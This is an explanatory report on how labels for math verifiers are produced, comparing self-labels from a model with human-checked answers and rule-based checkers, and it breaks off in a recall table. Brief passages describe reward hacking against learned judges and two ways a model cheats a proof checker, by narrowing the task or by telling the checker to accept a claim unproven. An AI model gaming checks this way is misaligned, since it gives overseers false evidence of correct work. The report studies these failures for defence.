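# Training and testing AI verifiers with human-verified answers instead of the model's own labels

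## Labels, checkers and verifiers

A language model that solves mathematics problems will get some of them wrong, and its wrong solutions can look correct. A verifier is a model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to supply rewards when they train the model that writes them. To build or test a verifier, they first need solutions with labels, which mark each one "correct" or "incorrect". Usually, people check the answers to a set of problems once, and a fixed program then compares every new solution with the stored answer. It is cheaper to let the model label its own solutions.

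### One problem and its labels

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes this problem among its examples. A kennel has three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The reference answer, which is stored with the problem, is 147 kilograms, because the shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs eat 6, for a total of 21 a day over seven days. One model-written solution follows these steps. Another calculates 5 × 7 = 35 for the shepherds and 2 × 7 = 14 for the bulldogs, then adds them to get 49. It leaves out the number of shepherds and the amount each bulldog eats.

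A person can label both solutions by reading them, which is slow and costs money. A checker is a fixed program with access to the reference answer, and it can compare the last number in each solution with 147. A model can also read each solution and give a verdict. If that model is the one being trained, the verdict is a self-label. Self-labels can also come from a vote, in which the model solves the problem many times and its most common answer counts as correct.

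A person and a checker would agree on these two solutions, but they don't always agree. Suppose a third solution adds the shepherd's 5 kilograms to the two bulldogs to get 7, multiplies by three shepherds to get 21, and multiplies by seven days to get 147. The reasoning makes no sense, but a checker that looks only at the final number will label the solution correct. Whether that label is an error depends on what it is supposed to mean. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a mistake if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only right answers. A label based only on the final number is a final-answer label. The more expensive alternative is a step label, which marks a single step of the reasoning.

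Checkers also reject some correct answers. A program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, though they are the same number. Developers therefore process answers before comparing them. The evaluation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, extracts the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary, and parses expressions with an algebra library before testing for equality. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against a test suite, and for formal mathematics, it is a proof checker such as Lean. The test suite or formal statement then serves as the reference answer.

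A checker works only on problems that somebody has already solved. In this report, a verifier judges a solution without the reference answer, so it can also be used on problems nobody has solved yet, which is the main reason to want one. Many papers use "verifier" for both. Some systems give a language model both the solution and the reference answer. The model replaces the checker's matching rule, but somebody still has to supply the reference answer. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator here. Papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy, and papers on prover-verifier games, in which one model writes solutions for another to judge, call it the prover.

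Developers use labels to train and test models. In training, a verifier learns to predict the labels, or a generator is rewarded for solutions labelled correct. In testing, the developer runs a finished verifier on new solutions and counts how often its verdicts match the labels. An occasional wrong label is only one bad example among very many in training, but in testing it directly affects the score. If two labels in a hundred are wrong, a flawless verifier scores 98%.

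### Counting label errors

A labeller (person, checker or model) can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an incorrect solution that it marks correct, and a false negative is a correct solution that it marks incorrect. Take 100 solutions, of which 40 really are correct, and an invented labeller that produces these counts:

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
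| Really correct | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Really incorrect | 12 (false positives) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The false-negative rate is the share of really correct solutions that the labeller rejects, 4 out of 40 or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of really incorrect solutions that it accepts, 12 out of 60 or 20%. A single number combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate} = 1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

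W. J. Youden proposed this index in 1950 for diagnostic tests, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply it to the rewards used in training. A perfect labeller has J = 1. At J = 0 the labels carry no information, and below zero they point the wrong way, so that a developer would do better to reverse them. J also has a direct reading. The labeller in the table accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, and J is the gap between the two. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and the errors depend on nothing else, the average label is

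$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label} \mid r^*] = \text{false-positive rate} + J \cdot r^*$$

Plain accuracy is a worse summary than J. A labeller that marks all 100 solutions incorrect has an accuracy of 60%, but its false-negative rate is 100% and its J is 0.

The false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that are marked incorrect, is 10% in the table. It is easily confused with the share of solutions marked incorrect that are actually correct, which is 4 of 52, or about 8%. The two can differ much more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The checker's false-negative rate could be much lower than that if it accepted most of the correct responses and rejected few responses overall.

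Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real labellers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model in the same role had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%, giving a J of about 0.50. These results fit a wider pattern in which answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though the survey lists exceptions on both sides. J is built from averages, so it also hides variation between answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on content. For example, a stock opening phrase can be enough to make a language model accept a wrong answer.

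### GSM8K and the verifier of 2021

The standard method for training a verifier on human-checked answers comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who first built GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems. They hired freelance contractors to write about a thousand problems, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to reach 8,500. Writers could start from seed questions generated by the language model GPT-3. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

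The group checked the answers by testing whether people agreed on them. After collecting the problems, it had workers solve every problem again, with no worker re-solving one of their own. If the new final answer differed from the original, the group repaired or discarded the problem. In a second round on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. The group estimated that this share of problems had serious errors or ambiguities, and added that more might contain subtle ones.

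To build the verifier, the group first trained a generator on the human-written solutions for two epochs (two passes through the data). They stopped there because longer training improved the generator's first guess but made its guesses more alike, and a verifier needs varied solutions to learn from. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. A checker labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the human-checked one, so thousands of checked answers produced hundreds of thousands of labels without anyone reading the solutions. Finally, the group trained a separate model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict these labels. It estimates the probability that a solution is correct and updates the estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word).

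At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, the verifier ranked them, and the top-ranked one became the answer. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to write solutions. The group equated the gain with a thirtyfold increase in model size. OpenAI, where the group worked, reported in its summary that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a GPT-3 model trained in the ordinary way, and that it scored 55% on a small test where a sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

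The verifier did not help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised the final answers before it learned anything more general about sound reasoning. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, performance improved as more candidate solutions were sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the argument.

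In one of their hand-picked examples, a verifier trained only on final-answer labels assessed a solution more accurately than its label did. The solution reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and the verifier gave it a low score. This counts as a false negative under the final-answer label, but the group says the verifier was right. A single selected example can't show how often this happens.

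Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their results that a model without a verifier would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, an estimate they themselves called naive. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) used the same method to pass 80% with small models. Training the generator on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier trained on the original GSM8K training questions brought it above 80%.

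### Labels as rewards

The same labels can train the generator directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The version that is now common uses an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The generator writes several solutions to one problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the generator to make solutions above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight solutions to the kennel problem reach 147, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution counts for about +1.73 and each incorrect one for about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the generator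 learns nothing from that problem.

If errors depend only on whether a solution is correct, subtracting the mean cancels the false-positive rate, which adds the same constant to every solution's average label. The remaining difference between correct and incorrect solutions is then proportional to J. *Tulu 3* itself used an older algorithm and a reward of 10 or 0, and about a quarter of its 30,000 problems and instructions came from the GSM8K training set. Its smaller model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the GSM8K test, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%, close to the ceiling.

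### What is in dispute

Some researchers hold that labels have to come from outside the model. A model that misreads the kennel problem while solving it may well misread it again while judging the answer, and training on that judgment then reinforces the error. The generator can also exploit a learned judge by finding wrong outputs that score well, which is called reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 did not use learned reward models in their large-scale reasoning training for this reason, and relied on rule-based rewards such as answer matching and code execution.

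Others think the model can often make its own labels. They argue that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one, so a model's outputs can improve when its own judgements filter or reweight them. The size of that improvement is called the generation-verification gap. Cobbe and colleagues shared the premise, but their result doesn't settle whether self-labels work, because their verifier learned from human-checked answers. Self-labels scale well because they need no reference answers, so a model can make them for any problem a developer can write down.

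The remaining position is that human-verified labels are also estimates. People make mistakes when they write and re-solve problems, checkers misread answers, and a matching final number is weak evidence that the steps were right. On this view, the choice between label sources depends on how many errors each one makes, what kind they are, and whether anyone has measured them. The GSM8K paper measured errors in its labels, but its figure of 1.7% counts disagreements between people, so it would miss a mistake that every contractor made in the same way.

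## The case against letting a model label its own data

The objection to self-labels is that a model judges its solutions with the same knowledge it used to write them, so it can accept its own mistakes. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the model has to find the original price, which is $50. The model has wrongly learned to undo a 20% discount by adding 20%, which gives $48. In ten attempts, it answers $48 five times, $50 three times, and something else twice because of arithmetic slips. If it applies the same rule when it judges these answers, it accepts the five $48s and rejects the rest, including all three correct ones. The training set goes from 30% correct to 0%. A majority vote would also choose $48, the most common answer.

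Training on the accepted solutions then makes $48 more likely. The updated model, with the bad rule reinforced, writes and judges the next round of solutions, and no outside information corrects it. Human labellers make mistakes too, but they have no special tendency to make the same ones as this model. If an annotator carelessly accepts one wrong solution in ten, most of the accepted solutions still answer $50. For this argument, the number of errors a labeller makes therefore matters less than whether they coincide with the generator's errors.

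But the shirt example is a worst case. If every wrong answer were a careless slip, the same model might catch most of them, and its labels would be useful. The strength of the objection depends on how many wrong solutions the model accepts as correct, which can be measured.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $t$ and incorrect ones at rate $f$. Of all the solutions, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is incorrect and accepted. The accepted set is therefore correct at rate

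$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Here $f$ is the false-positive rate and $t$ is one minus the false-negative rate, so $J = t - f$. Subtracting the starting share $p$ gives the improvement:

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The filter helps if $J$ is positive and does nothing if $J$ is zero. It also does nothing if $p$ is zero, since a filter can't keep correct solutions that nobody wrote. With $t$ fixed at 0.9, two values of $f$ give these results:

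| Correct before filtering | Correct after, $f$ = 0.32 | Correct after, $f$ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 81% |

In the right-hand column, the filter is nearly worthless even though it accepts nine in ten correct solutions. A developer who checked the verifier only on correct solutions would miss the problem.

The values of $p$ and $t$ in the table are illustrative, but the two values of $f$ come from an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen models each wrote 64 solutions to every problem in a large collection, which included 2,347 mathematics problems. Each model then judged a sample of all the models' solutions without seeing the reference answers. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured error detection only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong solution.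 Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, on knowledge and logical reasoning questions as well as mathematics. They mostly accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and close to 100% of those from the strongest generators. Even with $t$ at a perfect 1.0, the 50% row would reach only 55% when $f$ is 0.83.

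Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong, or never stating an answer. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently. To test this, the group had another model look for surface errors in wrong solutions, and found that they became rarer as generators improved. In terms of the shirt problem, slips disappear first and misconceptions remain, so filtering helps least when the generator is good. The group found the same pattern with models trained for extended reasoning and with a much larger open model.

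This evidence bears on self-labels only indirectly, since most of the verdicts were on other models' solutions. A model would presumably share more errors with its own solutions than with another model's. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues mention a concurrent study that found verification across model families particularly effective.

### The generation-verification gap

When one model plays both parts, a stronger model is a better judge but also writes errors that are harder to spot. Which effect wins shows in the size of the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it exactly. Let $U(G)$ be the expected score of generator $G$ on a task, and let $G_V$ be the same generator after verifier $V$'s scores have changed the weight of each output:

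$$\Pr\nolimits_{G_V}(y \mid x) \propto \Pr\nolimits_{G}(y \mid x)\cdot w(\text{score}_V(x,y))$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a solution, and $w$ turns the verifier's score into a weight. In a simple filter, $w$ is 1 for scores above a cut-off and 0 for the rest. The gap is the difference that the reweighting makes:

$$\text{gap}(G,V) = U(G_V) - U(G)$$

When a model labels its own data, $V$ and $G$ are the same model. If solutions score 1 or 0 and the filter only accepts or rejects, the gap on a single problem equals the improvement given by the filtering formula. The definition deliberately leaves out the training step because a model may score higher after training merely by learning to put its answer in the expected format. Song and colleagues saw this happen with two of their models.

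They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and judged each one once. The judging methods included a direct verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", a short written justification followed by a verdict or a score, and a knockout tournament between solutions. The tasks were GSM8K word problems, the harder MATH problems, trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles.

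On GSM8K the gains were small. Qwen-1.5 72B solved 74.6% of the problems before filtering and gained between 2.0 and 6.4 percentage points, depending on the method. Direct verdicts gave erratic results, lowering Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy by 5.6 points at one cut-off and raising it by 2.4 at another. Written justifications raised accuracy for every medium-sized and large model. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of self-labelling, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that had worked best, which can't be identified without reference answers.

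Song and colleagues write that small models have no positive gap with almost any method, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their GSM8K results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. With direct verdicts, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 to 4.6 points in three of the four settings but lost 6.6 in the fourth, and Llama-2 7B gained up to 2.3. When those two models had to justify their verdicts in writing, their gains stayed below one point. It would be fairer to say that the small models gained little or nothing from reasoned verdicts, and that direct verdicts sometimes helped and sometimes did serious harm.

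The group also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. The gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger. The second result agrees with a later finding by Zhou and colleagues. When both grew together, the gap showed no clear trend. For some methods, however, the relative gap grew, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. With those methods, larger models made fewer errors to begin with and removed a larger fraction of them. That is a point in favour of self-labels, although the trend was much less reliable in models trained to follow instructions.

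### Questions the judge cannot answer

An average gap can hide failure on the problems that matter most, those the model can't solve. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied how well "LLM judges", language models that grade text, can tell whether an answer to a conversational question is correct. One question in their dataset asks for a comparison of three ways a company can report its ownership of another, and the dataset stores a correctness label with each model's answer. The main result, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, was that judges performed significantly differently depending on whether they could answer the question themselves.

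Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers tend to assess a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. The verifier's own answer in effect becomes the reference, and on hard problems that answer is often wrong. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions in the hard set, its own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. The figure is an estimate because a model counted the mistakes, using the true answers.

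These are false negatives, and they add a second problem to the one in the table. As problems get harder, $t$ falls, while $f$ shows no consistent trend. A model that filters its own solutions will therefore discard a larger share of its correct ones on hard problems, and the solutions it keeps will lean towards problems it could already do. Making the verifier stronger is of limited help. On problems of medium difficulty, the abilities to solve and to judge rose together, with a correlation above 0.9. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the two detection rates levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

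*No Free Labels* proposes giving the judge a reference answer written by a person. According to *LLM Judges Are Measurement Systems, Not Oracles*, a review of such studies by the company OpenTrain, Krumdick and colleagues found that a weaker judge with stronger human references can beat a stronger judge with synthetic ones. If the result holds generally, it is one of the better arguments for paying people to write references, because it compares buying a better judge with buying better reference answers. A synthetic reference brings back the original problem, since a model has to know the answer to write it.

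Reference answers alone don't make a judge reliable, though. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues gave thirteen judges the reference answers to 400 trivia questions. Human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time on this task, but even the best judges' scores differed from human scores by up to five points, and many judges occasionally misgraded answers that matched the reference word for word. Those judges are now old, and GPT-4 Turbo was among the best of them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a newer paper on short-answer grading, reports that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

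### Choosing by perplexity

A model can also rank its outputs without writing a verdict. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under the model, so the output with the lowest perplexity is the one the model rates most probable. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) tested this ranking in *Beyond Model Collapse* on a task with a computable right answer. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix that ordinary software computes easily. They counted a prediction as correct if its relative error was within 1%.

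When the network chose the most probable token at each step, it was right on 20.2% of matrices. The group then had it keep 50 candidates for each matrix. The success rate was 60.4% when an outside check picked the most accurate candidate, but 19.2% when the network picked by perplexity, slightly below the original rate. For many matrices, the network produced a good answer but could not identify it from its own probabilities.

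The threefold difference is easy to overinterpret. The 60.4% is a ceiling because it assumes a selector that already knows the correct answer, and 50 varied guesses will land within 1% of that answer more often than one guess will, even if the extra hits are partly luck. The network also couldn't reason about its answers, as a language model does when it writes out a justification. The experiment does rule out using a model's confidence as a substitute for verified labels. Perplexity is computed from the same probabilities that generated the candidates, so it provides almost no independent check on them.

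### What happens to the errors in training

Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a filter has to be. They proved a result for an idealised case in which a model learns to sort points into two classes from unlimited data, and the filter's decisions about different examples are independent. In the notation used above, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

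$$\frac{t}{t+f}$$

Once more than half of the accepted labels are wrong, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. If the filter accepts 90% of correct labels ($t = 0.9$), training tolerates up to 74% wrong labels before filtering when the filter accepts 32% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.32$), and up to 52% when it accepts 83% of them ($f = 0.83$). Without a filter, the limit is 50%.

A very imperfect filter can be enough, which seems to help the defenders of self-labels. But the theorem was partly built to describe a filter that is a second classifier, which discards every label it disagrees with. If that classifier is the generator itself, it never disagrees, so it keeps every label, $t$ and $f$ are both 1, and the limit falls back to 50%. The objection to self-labels holds exactly in this simple setting, because the filter is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the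 generator's.

The group's training experiments with the eigenvalue network agree with the theory but don't fully test it. A network trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions did worse than the network that generated them. When a program kept only the predictions within 1% of the true value, accuracy nearly doubled. Imperfect filters gave intermediate results, but those filters let bad predictions through at random, whereas a model judging its own work would let through the ones that match its systematic errors.

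Song and colleagues came closer to the real case by repeatedly training each model on its own accepted solutions. With Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They also tracked how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem was right. This rate rose with each round for small $k$, so the typical answer got better, but it fell for large $k$ because the model no longer solved some problems it had occasionally solved before.

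The most useful comparison in the paper changes only the source of the labels. When the group trained the 7-billion-parameter model with labels from the reference answers, the decline at large $k$ did not appear. When it used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, the decline came back. The group attributes this to the judge accepting wrong answers on some questions, which the model then settles on. The decline with a larger judge shows that the problem can occur whenever the judge and the trained model share errors, even if they are different models. However, the comparison covers only one trained model and one set of school problems. The harm from a wrong label also depends on how the training uses it.

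### Self-correction and self-preference

Some of the early literature was more pessimistic. Jie Huang and colleagues titled their 2024 conference paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a conclusion that is now too strong as a general statement about models that judge their own work. In *Mind the Gap*, sampling many solutions and filtering them raised most of the models' GSM8K scores by a few points, with outside labels used only to help choose cut-offs. The gains ran out quickly, though. *Mind the Gap* also explains that some earlier successes may have looked larger than they were because part of what training adds can be better formatting.

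Other early studies tested whether judges favour their own outputs, a bias called self-preference. OpenTrain's review describes research in which language models recognised and favoured their own texts, and a later study that attributed GPT-4's preference to familiarity, because GPT-4 favoured text with low perplexity. Song and colleagues saw something similar when models graded their own solutions from 1 to 10. Every model they charted gave 10 most often.

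More recent evidence of self-favouritism is weaker. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus both as the judge and as one of the ten models it evaluated. To check for favouritism, the researchers had two independent judges re-grade all 16,800 answers. They found no significant positive bias. Qwen3.6-Plus favoured itself by 0.7 percentage points relative to one judge, and the sign was reversed relative to the other.

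This is reassuring about favouritism but does little to weaken the case against self-labels. A judge can apply the same standard to every model and still accept wrong answers that match its own misconceptions. Comparing judges with each other won't reveal an error they all share, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging a panel's scores can't remove one. In training, the relevant quantity is the rate at which a model accepts its own wrong answers, and measuring it requires correct labels from another source.

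### Where checking is easier than solving

The standard reply is that checking and solving are different tasks. Factoring 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking that its factors are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Someone with a poor method for factoring can still multiply. The shirt problem also has a simple check. Taking 20% off $48 gives $38.40, which is not the price in the shop, so a model that substituted its answer back into the problem would catch its own misconception. In both examples, judging an answer need not repeat the work of solving the problem, as the objection to self-labels assumes it does.

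It is less clear whether models check in this way. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem again, which loses most of the advantage. Verification still helped a lot in some cases. On moderately easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. But GPT-4o was a different and stronger model, and the benefit was greatest for fairly weak generators, whose errors are easy to see. With strong generators, the gain never exceeded about 10 points.

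The reply looks weakest for factual questions, because they require no reasoning and a model that doesn't know a fact has no obvious way to check it. In the trivia test by Song and colleagues, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of questions correctly and gained at most 0.3 points from its own verdicts. Other models' gains were mostly below one point and often negative.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found that models learn to recognise true statements and reject false ones well before they can supply the facts themselves. The researchers trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also kept the ability to verify the original facts better than the ability to produce them. GPT 5.4 and models from the Gemini 3 family could similarly confirm some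 real stock prices and basketball scores that they could not recall.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mainly supplied the candidates themselves, half of them correct and half altered. Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just produced, so the wrong answers were the ones it found most plausible. They also used only quick verdicts for trivia, while the later study asked for reasoning first. Self-labelling also works poorly when a model can recognise a fact but almost never produces it, because $p$ in the filtering formula is then close to zero. With $p$ at 1%, even a verifier with $t$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1 gives an accepted set that is only 8% correct. The model's ability to verify is then of little use for self-labelling unless the candidates come from another source.

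Davidson and colleagues found that after they replaced an invented fact with a new version, models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it along with the new one. Such a model might label its new answers well enough but mislabel older ones.

Feng and colleagues report a clearer success for self-selection. They trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human-written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity. A new model trained on those outperformed the original. Llama-3 wrote better summaries but was a worse selector, doing about as well as chance. Llama-2's selection task differed from the one in the eigenvalue experiment, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. It chose which articles to learn from, rather than choosing among answers to one problem, and the articles came from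 a larger pool than it had trained on, so new information entered the loop. The group suggests that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn. Selecting the summaries that best matched the human-written ones still worked best.

Sudoku should suit self-verification better than any of these tasks, since generalised sudoku is hard to solve and easy to check. Song and colleagues used 4 × 4 puzzles and gave the models explicit rules for checking rows, columns and quadrants. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%, a far larger gain than on any mathematics problem. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%. Yet most models gained nothing, including some that could improve their own answers on GSM8K. After seeing the results, the group guessed that the models' training data contained many examples of checked mathematics and few of checked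 sudoku. A short program can apply the same three rules to any finished grid without error.

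## The case for curated problems and a checker

Unlike sudoku, most problems don't come with rules that are enough to check an answer. A program that reads "$48" at the end of a solution to the shirt problem can't detect the error unless somebody has translated the problem into a formula or stored the answer. Storing the answer is usually simpler. With $50 on file, a checker rejects $48 however often the model produces it and however convincing the working looks. The checker might also wrongly reject "fifty dollars" because of how the answer is written. The main argument for the method is that this kind of mistake has little to do with the model's wrong idea about discounts.

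### From problems to labels

A dataset builder first chooses problems with a single answer that a program can recognise. Numerical answers are ideal, but proofs and explanations are unsuitable because two good ones can differ in every line. Multiple-choice questions qualify, but a model that guesses at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so a matching answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

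People then verify the answers, as the contractors for GSM8K did when they solved every problem a second time. This also exposes ambiguous problems. If the kennel problem asked only how much food the dogs need, one person might answer 21 kilograms for a day and another 147 kilograms for a week. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, so the builder would have to reword the problem or drop it.

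Finally, the builder sets some problems aside for testing. A verifier may have memorized the answers to problems it trained on, so only its verdicts on unseen problems show whether it can judge a solution. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems in GSM8K's standard split, slightly different from the round numbers in the original paper.

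Multiple-choice answer keys can also supply labels. The same paper used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions that includes the right options but no reasoning. The researchers had language models write the reasoning, then kept 15,000 responses that reached the right option to use as training data.

Choosing problems this way limits the kinds of answers in the dataset. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected reference answers from GSM8K, MATH and the larger Big-Math collection, and found sets or intervals in only 0.1% of them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, add that developers often leave out problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. Error rates measured on popular datasets therefore probably make checkers look more accurate than they are.

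### Inside an answer checker

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a model ends its solution with 0.5 in a marked box. The checker first extracts the answer by copying the contents of the box. If there is no box, it may take the last number in the solution or extract nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

Next, the checker normalises both answers by removing differences that don't affect the meaning. It deletes spaces, dollar signs and any full stop at the end. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language with several commands for a fraction, so the checker also replaces alternative commands for the same symbol with a single one.

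The comparison itself can have three stages. One of the four checkers that Xin tested works like this:

1. It compares the answers as text. "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings, so it goes on.
2. It converts both to numbers and accepts them if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference. Here both are 0.5, so it accepts the answer.
3. If the answers aren't plain numbers, it treats them as algebraic expressions and uses SymPy, a free algebra library, to test whether they are equal. For example, SymPy can expand (a + 5)(b + 2) and confirm that it equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10.

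The tolerance in the second stage allows for rounding, but it grows with the size of the reference answer. It is about 0.015 for a reference of 147, so 148 fails, but exactly 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. Xin gave this checker 1,287 whole-number answers that were wrong by one. It rejected all those with references below 10,000 and accepted the rest, while the other three checkers rejected all 1,287. If the kennel problem had asked for grams, the reference would be 147,000 and this checker would accept any answer within 14 grams of it.

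The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, is much more common. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. The problem gives two acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The reference answer is π/4, and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. If a checker extracts "45°" and strips the degree sign, the result doesn't match π/4 as text, as a number (π/4 is roughly 0.785), or as an expression (45 − π/4 isn't zero). The checker then labels a correct solution "incorrect".

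A programmer could add a rule that converts degrees to radians, then another for hours and minutes, but the list of rules would have no natural end. A language model can do the conversion without a special rule. In the same paper, a small reasoning model that received both answers worked out that 45° is π/4 and accepted the answer.

### Test suites and proof checkers

For programming problems, the checker stores test inputs and their expected outputs instead of an answer. It runs the submitted program on those inputs and compares the results. Two programs can look very different and both pass, so formatting causes little trouble. When a test suite makes a mistake, it is usually by accepting a wrong program, because the suite covers only some of the possible inputs and the program may fail only on others.

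A proof checker leaves no such gap, because it confirms that every step follows from the previous ones. But it can certify only the formal statement it receives, which may not express the problem its author intended. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also describes two ways a model can cheat to get a worthless program past the proof checker. The model can change the problem, for instance by adding a condition to a sorting task that the list must already be in order. Or it can use a command that tells the checker to accept a claim without proof.

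The training system in that paper checks every submission for both before it gives a reward. The model may add intermediate claims for the checker to prove, but it may not narrow the task. A submission that assumes what it should prove scores worse than no submission. In runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, such failures fell to almost zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third. So even with a proof checker, somebody has to decide what counts as the original question and keep the model from changing it.

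### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used answer checkers on four collections of mathematics problems and one of general science questions. They report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on science, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Recall was lower:

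| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
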